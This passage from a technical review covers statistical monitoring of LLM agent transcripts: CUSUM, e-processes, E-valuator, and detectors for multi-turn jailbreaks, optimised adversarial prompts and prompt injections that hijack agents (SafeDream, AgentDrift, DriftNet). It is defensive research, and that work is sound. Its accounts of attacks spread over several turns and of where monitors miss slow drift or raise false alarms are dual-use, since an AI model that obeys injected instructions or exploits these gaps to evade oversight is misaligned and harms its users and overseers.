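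The analysis covered 30 examples from each of seven tasks. At 90% confidence, 63% of the examples that required joining the last letters of four names had at least one changepoint, compared with 27–43% for maths and knowledge questions, 7% for stories and zero for simple coin-flip puzzles. In one question about an actress, the correct final answer remained the most likely until the 34th token. At that token the model named the wrong actress in an intermediate step, and almost all continuations then ended with her name. Many of the clearest changes occurred at tokens to which the model had assigned high probability, so unlikely tokens alone do not explain the changes.

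The percentages depend partly on how Bigelow and colleagues set up the model. The software rescales each series, so tiny movements in a flat series could look like breaks. To prevent this, they tuned a noise setting by hand and added random noise to the series. They also chose the distance measure that best matched their own judgement of where the changes were. Each new token also stays in the text, so its effect on the outcome tends to last. The series may therefore behave somewhat like a random walk, which a model of straight lines with independent noise can easily split into false segments.

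This study follows the tokens of a single answer, with no user or tool replies in between, so it doesn't directly test an agent's behaviour across turns. It measures how the answer could still end from each point, not how the model behaved there. An operator could adapt the design by restarting an agent from each turn and comparing the outcomes, but would have to restore the agent's files and tools each time. The original analysis already needed about a million tokens per answer.

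### Finding where the author changes

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Segmenting Human–LLM Co-authored Text via Change Point Detection*, used changepoints to separate the human and machine-written parts of a document. A detector scores each sentence for how likely it is to come from a language model, and the narrowest-over-threshold algorithm then finds breaks in the scores. Their approach sorts the resulting segments into two groups and labels the group with the higher average score as machine-written.

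Scores for short sentences are noisier, so the team replaced the ordinary means on each side of a possible break with weighted means. The ideal weight is one divided by the score's variance, but sentence length can be used instead. If the weight is the token count, a 40-token sentence counts eight times as much as a 5-token one. In theory, the weighted method's location error depends on the score variances of the sentences near the break, while the guarantee for the unweighted method depends on the noisiest sentence in the document.

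The team took 100 human-written documents from each of three collections and had models including GPT-5-mini and Claude 4.5 rewrite parts of them. The table shows the segmentation error for documents with one change of author, where lower is better:

| Method | Wikipedia passages | News | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted changepoints | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Unweighted changepoints | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
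| Classifying each sentence separately | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Asking a language model to find the boundaries | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Most of the improvement therefore came from treating the sentences as a series, and the weights added almost nothing. The weighted and unweighted versions also tied at 0.36 on real documents that people had written with a model's help. The weighted version did better when the units varied greatly in length, as in a test with paragraphs of one to eight sentences. Both versions found too many breaks in some collections. In the stories, which had one true break each, the weighted version found an average of 2.6 extra breaks and the unweighted version 1.0.

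Weighting could help with transcripts too, because an average such as mean token entropy is usually less noisy over a 400-token reply than over a 10-token one. It's less clear that a judge's grade becomes more reliable as replies get longer. But Li and colleagues tested changes between authors, using a score designed to tell those authors apart, and their method assumes that the text alternates between two kinds of segment. When an agent's behaviour shifts, the same model usually keeps writing, and its score may drift gradually to a level not seen before.

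## How can a shift or attack be flagged while the conversation is running?

A live monitor must flag a shift using only the turns so far, whereas an analyst searching a finished transcript for changepoints can use later turns to judge whether a possible break was real. After each turn, the monitor either raises an alarm or waits for more evidence, and waiting gives a hijacked agent more time to act.

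### Adding up small excesses

The classic live method is the CUSUM, a running sum that the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for inspecting factory output. If xₜ is the score at turn t and higher scores are worse, the sum is:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k), starting from S₀ = 0

The monitor raises an alarm when Sₜ exceeds a threshold h. The reference value k lies between the normal score and a score that would worry the operator. Scores below k lower the sum, but never below 0, so a long run of low scores cannot offset later high ones.

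Suppose a judge model rates the risk in each reply from 0 to 1, with k = 0.35 and h = 0.6:

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Score minus k | −0.15 | −0.05 | −0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Sum Sₜ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

The scores rise at turn 4, and the alarm comes at turn 7. A monitor that reacted to any single score of 0.5 would have caught the rise immediately, but it would also react whenever a healthy agent had one bad turn. The turn after the sum's last zero, here turn 4, is a rough estimate of when the trouble began.

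### Delay, false alarms and dependence

The detection delay is the time between the shift and the alarm, which is three turns in this example, or four if the first shifted turn is counted, as some authors do. The false-alarm rate is the share of unchanged transcripts that trigger an alarm at any turn. For streams with no natural end, statisticians instead use the average run length, which *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) defines as the expected time to an alarm when nothing has changed.

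Raising h makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones. The table gives approximate values from standard theory for independent, normally distributed scores, with k set half a standard deviation above the average score during normal behaviour and h measured in standard deviations.

| h | Average run length | Turns needed to detect a rise of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 6 |
| 4 | 340 | 8 |
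| 5 | 930 | 10 |

Raising the alarm threshold h by one unit delays detection by about two turns and nearly triples the average run length, which is the average number of turns before a false alarm. With h = 4, roughly 7% of 30-turn transcripts with no shift would trigger an alarm.

Those figures don't hold when neighbouring scores depend on each other, because chance high scores then come in runs and the sum accumulates them. If the lag-1 autocorrelation is 0.5, a rough calculation gives an average run length of 40 to 80 turns for h = 4, instead of 340. Between a quarter and a half of unchanged 30-turn transcripts would then trigger an alarm. So many false alarms would probably lead an operator who took h from a textbook table to switch the monitor off.

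*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026), a discussion article without experiments, proposes a framework that allows for this dependence. The framework's three parts are representation, validity and monitoring. Xie represents each exchange as a prompt, a reply and any feedback, where the prompt may depend on everything that came before. Each exchange yields a score, and validity means that a statistical guarantee should hold over the whole dependent stream of scores, not only for one answer. The monitor raises an alarm the first time a statistic calculated from the scores so far crosses a threshold.

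Xie suggests that a change in such a stream may be best defined as a change in the distribution of the next score given the past. Under this definition, three poor replies in a row are not evidence of a shift if a healthy agent often produces such runs after one mistake. Xie adds that after a real change, the old calibration may need to be suspended and rebuilt.

One way to apply this is to predict each score from the previous one and run the CUSUM on the prediction errors, but as with offline methods, this shrinks a lasting jump after its first turn. It is simpler to run the monitor on a few hundred unchanged transcripts of the same agent, record the highest value of Sₜ in each, and set h so that only 5% of these highest values exceed it. These transcripts already contain the usual dependence between scores, so the operator doesn't need to model it. This second method seems the better default,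 provided the new conversations resemble the old ones.

### Attacks that build up over several turns

Some users try to get past a model's safeguards by spreading a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages. Each message alone may not look bad enough to block, so the CUSUM is a natural way to detect these attacks.

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that reads the internal activations of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, just before each reply. A trained network turns the activations into a risk score, which the monitor converts to log-odds and adds to a running total (CUSUM). When the total is high but still below the alarm threshold, a second network simulates how it might develop over the next three turns, once assuming the user is attacking and once assuming the user is harmless. A large gap between the two forecasts triggers an early alarm.

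The alarm came before the first harmful reply by an average lead of 1.06 to 1.20 turns on three collections of conversations. Guard models that judged each turn separately had negative average leads, so they typically raised the alarm after the model had complied. Conversations in the main collection average about five turns, so a lead of one turn is substantial.

Removing parts of the system showed what each contributed on that collection:

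| Version | Attacks caught | Benign conversations flagged | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 turns |
| Without CUSUM | 93.8% | 13.8% | 1.49 turns |
| Without simulated futures | 75.4% | 10.2% | 0.53 turns |

Without the CUSUM, the system caught more attacks, and caught them earlier, but raised many more false alarms. A stricter threshold might have had a similar effect to adding the CUSUM, so the comparison doesn't show how much accumulation helps. A fairer test would compare the two versions at the same false-alarm rate.

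Another weakness is that GPT-4o wrote the benign conversations, while a different system produced the attacks. The topics were matched, but the monitor may still have learned to distinguish the two systems' writing as well as to recognise attacks. The 7.9% false-positive rate would also be a problem in practice. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, the monitor would raise roughly 90 false alarms for every attack it caught.

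Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, applied the CUSUM within a single prompt to detect text that software had optimised to break a model's safeguards, placed after an ordinary-looking request. They tracked the model's uncertainty about each next token as it read the prompt. They calculated the baseline, a median and a robust measure of spread, from the operator's fixed instructions at the start.

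They tested six open models on 1,012 attack prompts and 1,012 benign ones, chosen so that average word predictability could not separate the two groups. On LLaMA-2-7B, the AUC was 0.88. The F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the best method based on fixed windows of text. About 80% of the prompts that triggered an alarm were attacks, and in all of these the alarm came inside the adversarial text.

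Accumulating the signal across tokens mattered more here than which signal was used. On LLaMA-2-7B, replacing a one-token window with a CUSUM raised F1 from 0.70 to 0.82 when the signal was uncertainty, and from 0.73 to 0.87 when it was how surprising each token was. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tuned the threshold separately for each method, so their results are better evidence for the CUSUM than SafeDream's.

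They do not claim the classical guarantees on delay and false alarms, because successive tokens are strongly dependent and entropy is only a stand-in for the statistic the theory requires. Their main setting, k = 0, equals the expected normal average of the standardised series, so the sum does not tend to drift back towards zero during normal text. In theory, this makes long harmless prompts more likely to trigger an alarm than short ones. The series is computed from the user's text, so it can warn of an attack but cannot show whether the agent's behaviour changed.

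### What accumulation cannot do

Corll (2026), in *Amplify, Don't Create*, tested whether accumulating scores over a transcript helps detect malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads. A fixed detector scored every event, such as a user message or a tool's output, and a CUSUM accumulated the scores. The CUSUM's reference value k was the median score of harmless events.

In the first test, with 9 attacked and 40 benign transcripts, the detector's AUC for single events was 0.766. Scoring each transcript by its highest CUSUM value raised the AUC by 0.092 (95% interval 0.025 to 0.155), to 0.858.

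Much of that improvement may not come from accumulation, because the first figure is for ranking events and the second is for ranking whole transcripts. Ranking transcripts by their highest single score gave an AUC of 0.828, and the remaining difference of 0.031 could easily be chance (−0.033 to 0.100). Corll expected this because the attacks in that test were concentrated in a few obvious events.

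The second test spread weaker malicious instructions over several steps. In transcripts where agents worked with code repositories, these instructions raised the CUSUM more than harmless insertions did (AUC 0.708). The highest single score didn't separate the two groups (AUC 0.417). Accumulation should produce this pattern, but the result comes from four attacked and six harmless transcripts.

When Corll tried a wider range of actions, the detector gave malicious and harmless steps nearly the same scores, and the CUSUM's AUC fell to 0.167, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Changing k did not help. One low value of k seemed to separate the groups, but it mostly picked out long tasks, because the sum grows with every turn when k is below the average score of normal turns. A CUSUM can add up a small difference between bad and normal turns only if the scores contain one.

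Corll also warns against counting repeated runs as independent evidence. Four models attempting the same three tasks produce twelve transcripts, but the number of independent cases is closer to three because the transcripts share the structure of those tasks.

### Learning from labelled steps

A CUSUM needs a baseline and a direction of change to detect. A developer with enough labelled examples can instead train a model to recognise the steps of an attack.

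*AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) provides 12,536 synthetic transcripts for this purpose, covering email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical records. Each of the 71,024 steps has one of four labels: benign, injection point (the agent reads a malicious instruction it later obeys), hijacked, or failed injection (the agent reads such an instruction and refuses). The collection has 5,536 successful attacks, 1,500 failed attacks, 4,000 ordinary transcripts, and 1,500 harmless transcripts with suspicious-looking content, such as a genuine request to forward a report to the company's auditors.

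The labels also help an operator find the document containing the attacker's instruction. In 900 of the attacked transcripts, the agent reads the instruction but continues the user's task for some steps before acting on it, so a changepoint in a behaviour score would mark only the step where the agent acts.

A simple baseline that looked for suspicious words and recipients outside the user's organisation caught 55.4% of the attacks. It caught 88.0% of those in which the agent obeyed the attacker until the end, but only 23.1% of the delayed ones and 8.2% of those in which the agent went astray for one or two steps and then recovered.

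*DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) then trained a small neural network on the labels. The network receives the text of each step and features showing whether the agent's action went to someone outside the user's known contacts. On 1,722 test transcripts, whose tasks did not appear in the training data, it detected attacked transcripts with an F1 of 0.983. It identified the exact injection point in 98.7% of the 775 attacked transcripts. It flagged none of the 218 failed attacks, 6 of the 204 suspicious-looking harmless transcripts and 8 of the 525 ordinary ones.

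The near-perfect results probably reflect the data as much as the method. One model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote all the transcripts. In the failed attacks, it was told to have the agent explain its refusal, and these explanations average 54 words, which makes them easy to recognise. In four of the five areas, many fictional users also appear in only one type of transcript. A lookup based on the user's identity alone separates attacked transcripts from the rest with 86% accuracy, and DriftNet's text input includes names and addresses that could identify the user.

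DriftNet is also mainly a tool for examining finished logs. It reads each transcript in both directions, so its label for step 5 can depend on what the agent did at step 8. An operator could rerun it after every step, but the published accuracy comes from complete transcripts of 3 to 11 steps, and early labels could change as more steps arrive. Supervised labelling is likely to beat a CUSUM on attacks that resemble its training data, but there may be no labelled examples of slow drift or new kinds of attack.

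### Why testing after every turn fails

If an operator runs an ordinary significance test after every turn and stops when the p-value falls below 5%, each extra test adds a chance of a false alarm. The same problem arises when searching a finished transcript for its largest break. With 30 independent tests, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%.

Tests on a growing transcript share most of their data, so the real figure is lower. For independent normal scores with a known variance, it is about 25% after 20 tests and 32% after 50, and it approaches 100% as the stream continues. Dividing the 5% among 30 planned tests fixes the problem, but each test then needs a p-value of 0.17% or less, and the operator must know in advance how long the conversation will last.

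*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) shows that repeated tests can fail badly. It considers companies that use a judge model to score their product's responses and watch for a decline. Each stream contained 1,200 responses from separate evaluations, not turns of one conversation. At every fifth position, the judge also scored one of 200 fixed responses that people had already rated. A common check on the judge compares its recent scores with the human ratings, using a z-test at the 5% level after each new score.

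When neither the product nor the judge changed, this procedure raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams built from one dataset and 67% of those from another. When the judge changed at position 300, 16 of 60 alarms in the first dataset and 10 of 60 in the second came before the change.

### Fair bets and the 1/α threshold

An e-process is a measure of evidence that an operator can check after every turn without this problem. It is easiest to understand as the winnings from a fair bet.

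Suppose a judge flags 10% of a healthy agent's turns, and the operator fears a shift that would raise this to 40%. The monitor starts with a stake of 1. After each turn, it multiplies the stake by how likely the judge's result is under the shift, divided by how likely it is for a healthy agent. A flag multiplies the stake by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and a turn without a flag multiplies it by 0.6/0.9 = 2/3. For a healthy agent, the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1, so the stake's expected value stays at 1.

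Let Mₜ be the stake after turn t, and let the monitor stop when the stake first reaches 1/α or when the transcript ends. No stopping rule can make a fair bet profitable, so the expected stake at that point is at most 1. If p is the probability of reaching 1/α, the transcripts that do so contribute at least p × 1/α to the expected stake. The others contribute at least 0, because the stake is never negative. Therefore:

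p/α ≤ 1, and so p ≤ α

This result is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. For a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, the threshold is 1/0.05 = 20. In the example, three flags in a row raise the stake to 64 and trigger an alarm. Two flags raise it to 16, a turn without a flag lowers it to 10.7, and another flag raises it to 42.7, which also triggers an alarm. The 5% limit holds for the whole transcript, however long it is and however often the operator checks it.

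Dependence between turns is still a problem, because the bet must be fair at every turn, given everything that has happened so far. Suppose a healthy agent's chance of a flag rises to 40% just after another flag, because one mistake tends to lead to another. The expected multiplier after a flag is then 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 2, so the stake doubles on average and the 5% guarantee fails. To keep the bet fair, the monitor would need to use the correct probability of a flag at each turn, given the earlier turns.

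A single stake also reacts slowly to a late shift. After ten turns without a flag it has fallen to 0.017, and it would take six flags in a row to reach 20. Zhou and colleagues use an e-detector, which starts a new stake of 1 at every turn. One version adds up all the current stakes and raises an alarm when the total reaches 1/α. For a healthy agent, the expected total after t turns is t, so the expected total at the alarm cannot exceed the expected number of turns until the alarm (the average run length). The average run length is therefore at least 1/α turns.

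This guarantee is weaker than Ville's. A threshold of 20 guarantees only that false alarms come after at least 20 turns on average, which is of little use in a 30-turn conversation. A threshold of 600 limits the chance of a false alarm within 30 turns to 30/600, or 5%. The e-detector then needs only four flags in a row after ten quiet turns to raise an alarm, compared with six for the single stake.

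Zhou and colleagues also let the monitor base each new bet on all earlier observations. A language model can therefore read the earlier text, guess what has changed and bet on that guess. In tests on reviews, photographs and AI-written clinical notes, adaptive monitors generally detected changes sooner than monitors that watched for one fixed kind of change. They estimated normal behaviour from just 30 earlier examples, although the mathematical guarantee strictly holds only as that number grows. The method assumes independent observations, which is more reasonable for separate clinical notes than for consecutive turns in a conversation.

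### E-valuator

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, used an e-process to stop agents that are likely to fail. A verifier, which is a model that rates an agent's progress, gives a score after every step. The method then compares how likely the scores so far are in failing and in successful transcripts:

Mₜ = p₀(s₁, …, sₜ) / p₁(s₁, …, sₜ)

Here p₀ is the density of the scores in transcripts that end in failure, and p₁ is their density in transcripts that succeed. The ratio averages 1 over successful transcripts, because multiplying it by p₁ leaves p₀, which integrates to 1 over all possible scores. The formula uses the joint density of the whole sequence, so it allows for any dependence between steps. If the densities are exact, no other e-process accumulates evidence of failure faster on a logarithmic scale.

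In practice nobody knows these densities. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore collect calibration transcripts with known outcomes and train one classifier per step to estimate the probability of success, g, from the scores up to that step. If π is the overall share of successful transcripts, the ratio is:

Mₜ = (1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π)

If 60% of transcripts succeed and the classifier gives the current one a 20% chance of success after five steps, the ratio is 0.8/0.2 × 0.6/0.4 = 6. A ratio of 6 is some evidence of failure, but it is well below 20.

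Because the ratio is only an estimate, Ville's threshold may no longer control false alarms. A version that relied on it exceeded the promised false-alarm rate on two of the three datasets in the main comparison. The method instead sets its threshold from a separate set of successful calibration transcripts, using the highest ratio that each one reached. Under the paper's settings, this step alone needs at least 116 successful transcripts to keep the total false-alarm rate within 5%. A few hundred calibration transcripts were enough overall.

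On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles, E-valuator stopped 78% of the failing transcripts and 31% of the successful ones, with the false-alarm limit set at 40%. Using the raw verifier score instead caught 84% of the failures but stopped 60% of the successes. These rates may be acceptable when the aim is to reduce computing costs, but a monitor that interrupts users would need a far lower false-alarm limit.

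An alarm from E-valuator means the agent looks likely to fail. An agent that was always going to fail can trigger it without any change in behaviour. To detect hijacking instead, an operator would need calibration transcripts labelled as hijacked or healthy.

A simpler method may do nearly as well as E-valuator. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that raises an alarm whenever a single verifier score crosses a threshold calibrated on past transcripts. They compared it with E-valuator on mathematical reasoning, single responses to harmful requests, and multi-turn conversations in which testers tried to provoke harmful replies. All the monitors generally kept false alarms within the chosen limit. The strict version of the single threshold caught about as many wrong answers in mathematics as E-valuator. In the multi-turn data, E-valuator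 caught more of the harmful conversations than any other method, but every method missed at least a fifth of them.

The single threshold raised its alarms earlier on all three tasks. But Schirmer and colleagues averaged the delay only over the failures each method caught, so a method that also catches difficult cases late in the transcript will look slower, even if it is just as fast on the easy ones.

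Sadhuka and colleagues had tested nearly the same single-threshold idea and found it far weaker, catching only 36% of failures on HotpotQA. Verifier quality might explain the difference. Schirmer and colleagues used a model trained to check mathematical steps, while the HotpotQA verifier was a general chat model asked for a probability. If each score already summarises the transcript well, combining it with earlier scores helps less.

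### Did the agent change, or the judge?

A live monitor that depends on a judge model can also raise an alarm because the judge has changed. A provider may update the model behind an API without notice, and every later score may shift even though the agent behaves as before.

Li's study uses 200 fixed responses to distinguish a change in the judge from a change in the product. A change in the product cannot affect these responses, so if the judge's scores for them move away from the human ratings, the judge must have changed. Li ran one e-process on the product's scores and another on the fixed responses. If the fixed-response e-process raises an alarm before the product one does, or within a set number of items after it, the method attributes the shift to the judge.

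The e-process on the fixed responses raised false alarms in about 3% of unchanged streams, within its limit of 10%. In one dataset, it detected a real switch to a more lenient judge model in 97% of streams. The Page-Hinkley test, a relative of the CUSUM, detected the switch in only 8% when calibrated to a similar false-alarm limit. In the other dataset, the e-process detected the switch in 83% of streams and the Page-Hinkley test in 40%.

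A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it made the product appear to get worse. With a waiting period of 300 items, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 streams in one dataset and all 120 in the other. This works only if the fixed responses trigger their alarm quickly enough. In a simulated judge change with a shorter waiting period and only 50 fixed responses, one scored every 20 items, the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 98 of 120 streams.

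The lenient switch took a median of about 500 items to detect in both datasets, or roughly 100 scores of fixed responses. Most conversations are far shorter than that. But an operator monitoring one transcript doesn't have to spread the check over many items. When an alarm sounds at turn 25, the operator can have the judge rescore the whole fixed set at once and compare the results with its earlier scores.

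## How large must a shift be for one transcript to reveal it?

When a monitor raises no alarm or a regression shows no significant effect, either the agent's behaviour didn't change or the transcript held too little information to show it. To tell these apart, the analyst needs the test's power, its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. The same test on the same transcript can have 95% power for a large jump and 10% for a small one. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) therefore advises calculating power for the smallest change that would matter in practice, and treating a negative result as uninformative if that power is below 80%.

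### The 40-turn regression

A two-sided test at the 5% level gives a significant result when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the test to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect (80% power), the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors larger than that, or 2.8 in total. For 90% power, it must be 1.16 times as large again as the effect needed for 80%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses the 2.8 rule to compare versions of a model.

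In the 40-turn example with a reminder after turn 20, the standard error of the level change is 0.63 noise standard deviations if the turns are independent, so the smallest level change detectable with 80% power is about 1.8 standard deviations. With a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.5, the rough inflation factor of √3 raises this to about 3.1. If a judge's grades on a 1–5 scale average 3 before the reminder, with a noise standard deviation of one grade, the average can change by at most two grades, which is less than the 3.1 required.

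The rough factor overcorrects when the shift is a jump. With the exact standard error for ordinary regression, the detectable jump is 2.6 standard deviations, and with generalised least squares and a known autocorrelation it is 2.3. The reminder in the example raised the score by 1.5 standard deviations. A correctly calibrated test would detect that jump about 66% of the time if turns were independent, but only about 36% of the time with an autocorrelation of 0.5, so the analyst would usually miss the effect if turns were autocorrelated to that degree.

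Slope changes are also hard to detect. With independent noise, the slope must change by 0.15 standard deviations per turn to be detected with 80% power, which adds up to 2.9 standard deviations by turn 40.

Published power tables can understate the shift needed. Linden (2025), in *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length*, simulated single series of 10 to 100 points and tested them with Newey-West standard errors. For 20 points and an autocorrelation of 0.5, the required level change converts to about 2.6 noise standard deviations, whereas the exact standard error for that design implies 3.2. Some of the test's apparent power therefore comes from Newey-West standard errors being too small in short series.

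*Beta Regression with Autoregressive Errors for Interrupted Time Series Analysis* (2026) simulated proportions with strong, lasting dependence and found that its method's power to detect a small effect fell from 54% to 34% as the series grew from 100 to 400 points. Power fell because the longer series gave more realistic standard errors, which removed some of the spurious detections.

### An early or late event

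A short segment on either side of the event makes both estimates less precise. These are the smallest changes with 80% power in a 40-turn transcript, in noise standard deviations:

| Event after turn | Level change, independent noise | Level change, r = 0.5 (rough factor) | Slope change per turn, independent noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 0.15 |
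| 30 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 0.31 |
| 35 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 0.89 |

A jump is harder to estimate when the event comes early than when it comes late, because the baseline is fitted to fewer turns and must be extended to a turn it doesn't include. A moderate imbalance between the number of turns before and after the event has little effect on estimates of the level change but a large effect on estimates of the slope change. Linden found the same pattern when moving the event from the middle of the series to one third or two thirds of the way through.

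A longer conversation after the reminder can't fully make up for a short baseline. With 20 turns before the reminder and independent noise, the forecast from the baseline alone has a standard error of 0.46 standard deviations, so 80% power would require a jump of 1.3 standard deviations even with unlimited turns after the reminder.

A shift is easier to detect when the normal level is already known. In *Power Computations for Intervention Analysis*, McLeod and Vingilis (2005) use a model with no trends, an autocorrelation of 0.5 and 24 observations before the event. Detecting a jump of 1.5 standard deviations with 90% power takes 23 observations after the event, but only 10 if the normal level is known. An operator might estimate that level from the agent's other transcripts, provided this conversation would have had the same level without the shift.

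### A collapse within twenty turns

Conversations of 100 turns should make detection easier. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested this with dialogues in which a user reports events and asks one question per turn. For example, the user might report that a warehouse received 40 crates, then ask how many it now holds. Other dialogues concerned budgets, laboratory containers and project milestones. A program calculated the correct answer at every turn, so accuracy was known throughout.

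GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each worked through 30 dialogues in two conditions. In one, the model received the whole conversation, including its own earlier answers, with no indication of which were wrong. In the other, it received only the current message and a correct summary of the situation, written by the program. Şenol set the difficulty separately for each model, keeping it constant in 12 of the 30 dialogues and changing it at scheduled turns in the other 18.

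Models that received the full history answered about 60% of the questions correctly over turns 1 to 5 but only about 10% from turn 21 onwards, even when the questions got no harder. With the verified summary, accuracy over the whole dialogue was 52 to 59 percentage points higher. In the dialogues that stayed easy, accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was 82–86% with the summary and 10–14% with the full history.

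The summary shortens the input, removes old replies and corrects any mistaken totals, so the comparison can't show which of these changes prevented the collapse. In the other experiment, Şenol removed only the model's earlier replies from 48 short maths conversations. GPT-4o-mini then solved 90% of the tasks instead of 69%, and Mistral-7B solved 35% instead of 6%. Llama-4 Scout also improved, but not significantly.

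All these models are well behind today's best. Şenol left out a stronger open model, Gemma 4 31B, because it was too accurate even on the hardest questions available. Current agents may therefore not collapse on these tasks, but the monitoring problems would still apply to any agent that did.

### Scores that miss the failure

An operator usually doesn't know the correct answers, so Şenol looked for other scores that might warn of the collapse. Coherence measured whether consecutive steps in a reply contradicted each other. Consistency measured how often repeated replies to the same input reached the same answer, and stability measured how similar their reasoning was in wording and meaning.

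| Score, GPT-4o-mini with full history | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Coherence barely fell and stability rose. Consistency fell, but mostly after accuracy was already lost, and it rose over turns 6 to 15 while accuracy halved. A model with the wrong stock count can reason from it without contradiction and reach the same wrong answer every time.

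With more turns, a monitor could establish that stability had risen, but not whether the agent was getting better or worse, so these scores would still not be useful warnings. Şenol computed the scores based on repeated replies at every turn only for GPT-4o-mini, so the rise in stability over 100 turns comes from one model. The tests on the short maths conversations, however, pooled three models, and none detected a relationship between any of the three scores and later failure.

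### Monitors without a stable baseline

A detector also needs a period of normal behaviour for comparison. Şenol tried five detectors, including the CUSUM, and set their thresholds using the dialogues with constant difficulty. With the full history, accuracy collapsed in those dialogues too, starting from the first turn. For most detector settings applied to accuracy, no threshold kept false alarms to 5%. Detectors applied to the other scores caught at most 11% of the scheduled changes in difficulty within 33 turns.

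A segmented regression would have the same problem. If a reminder arrived at turn 21 and had no effect, the regression could still make it look as if the reminder had stopped the decline.

The verified summary removed the collapse, leaving only the scheduled changes to detect. Şenol developed detection rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to Llama and Gemma. A CUSUM on accuracy, averaged over the latest 20 turns, detected 6 of 18 changing dialogues with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma. A rule based on coherence raised alarms in 11 of the 18 changing dialogues and 6 of the 12 unchanged ones with Llama, and in 16 and 3 with Gemma.

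Part of the CUSUM's poor result came from its design. It needed 20 turns to fill its first window and then ignored the next 20 averages, so it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, although some changes came at turn 34. After seeing the results, Şenol tested a version that used individual turns, with turns 1 to 30 as the baseline. This version caught 13 to 15 of the 18 changing dialogues per model when applied to accuracy, but with Llama it also raised alarms in 3 of the 12 unchanged ones. It caught only 5 to 8 when applied to coherence, usually later than the accuracy alarm.

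Another detector, ADWIN, never raised an alarm because Şenol's code left out a term in its threshold. Rerunning the analyses with the corrected version didn't change the conclusions. At a controlled false-alarm rate, no monitor consistently raised an alarm before the accuracy alarm across models. The redesigned CUSUM was a post hoc check, so its better detection rates need confirmation on new dialogues.

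### The smallest drop one stream can show

Even an error-free score with a stable baseline gives limited information in a short window. Suppose an agent answers correctly with probability 0.8, and a monitor tracks the share of correct answers over 20 turns. A single answer, scored 0 or 1, has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4, so the share has a standard deviation of 0.4/√20, or about 0.089.

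For a 5% false-alarm rate on a single look, the alarm threshold must be 1.645 standard deviations below 0.8, at about 0.65. For 80% power, the new accuracy must be another 0.84 standard deviations below the threshold. If accuracy falls by δ to p₁, the condition is:

δ ≥ [1.645 × 0.4 + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))] / √20

With p₁ = 0.56, the right-hand side is 0.24, which equals the drop from 0.8, so the smallest detectable drop is about 0.24. The normal approximation slightly underestimates this drop because the share of correct answers can only move in steps of 0.05. In an exact calculation, the alarm is raised at 12 or fewer correct answers, and the smallest detectable drop is about 0.27.

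A live monitor tests for a drop after every turn. Dividing the 5% false-alarm rate among the 67 tests from turn 34 to turn 100 raises the critical value from 1.645 to about 3.2 and the smallest detectable drop to 0.38. This correction is stricter than necessary because neighbouring windows share 19 of their 20 turns, but positive dependence between the answers makes the smallest detectable drop larger. The formula also assumes that every turn in the window comes after the change, so it allows no alarm until 20 turns of worse answers have passed.

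Şenol also simulated the actual detectors, with accuracy starting at 0.8. In a single stream, they detected 80% of the drops within 33 turns only when accuracy fell by about 0.5. The scheduled changes in the real dialogues were 0.1 to 0.3, so most were too small for these monitors to detect reliably, however well the score tracked performance.

### Pooling transcripts

Averaging m dialogues at each turn divides the smallest detectable drop by roughly √m. The table shows Şenol's results for 80% detection:

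| Dialogues pooled | Formula, one look | Formula, 67 looks | Simulated detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.38 | about 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| 18 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

In the real dialogues with verified summaries, a CUSUM on groups of six detected all three kinds of scheduled change with both Llama and Gemma. But each model had only two unchanged groups, and one of Gemma's triggered an alarm. Even with no alarms in two groups, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 78% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). An operator would need 59 unchanged groups without an alarm to show that the rate is below 5%.

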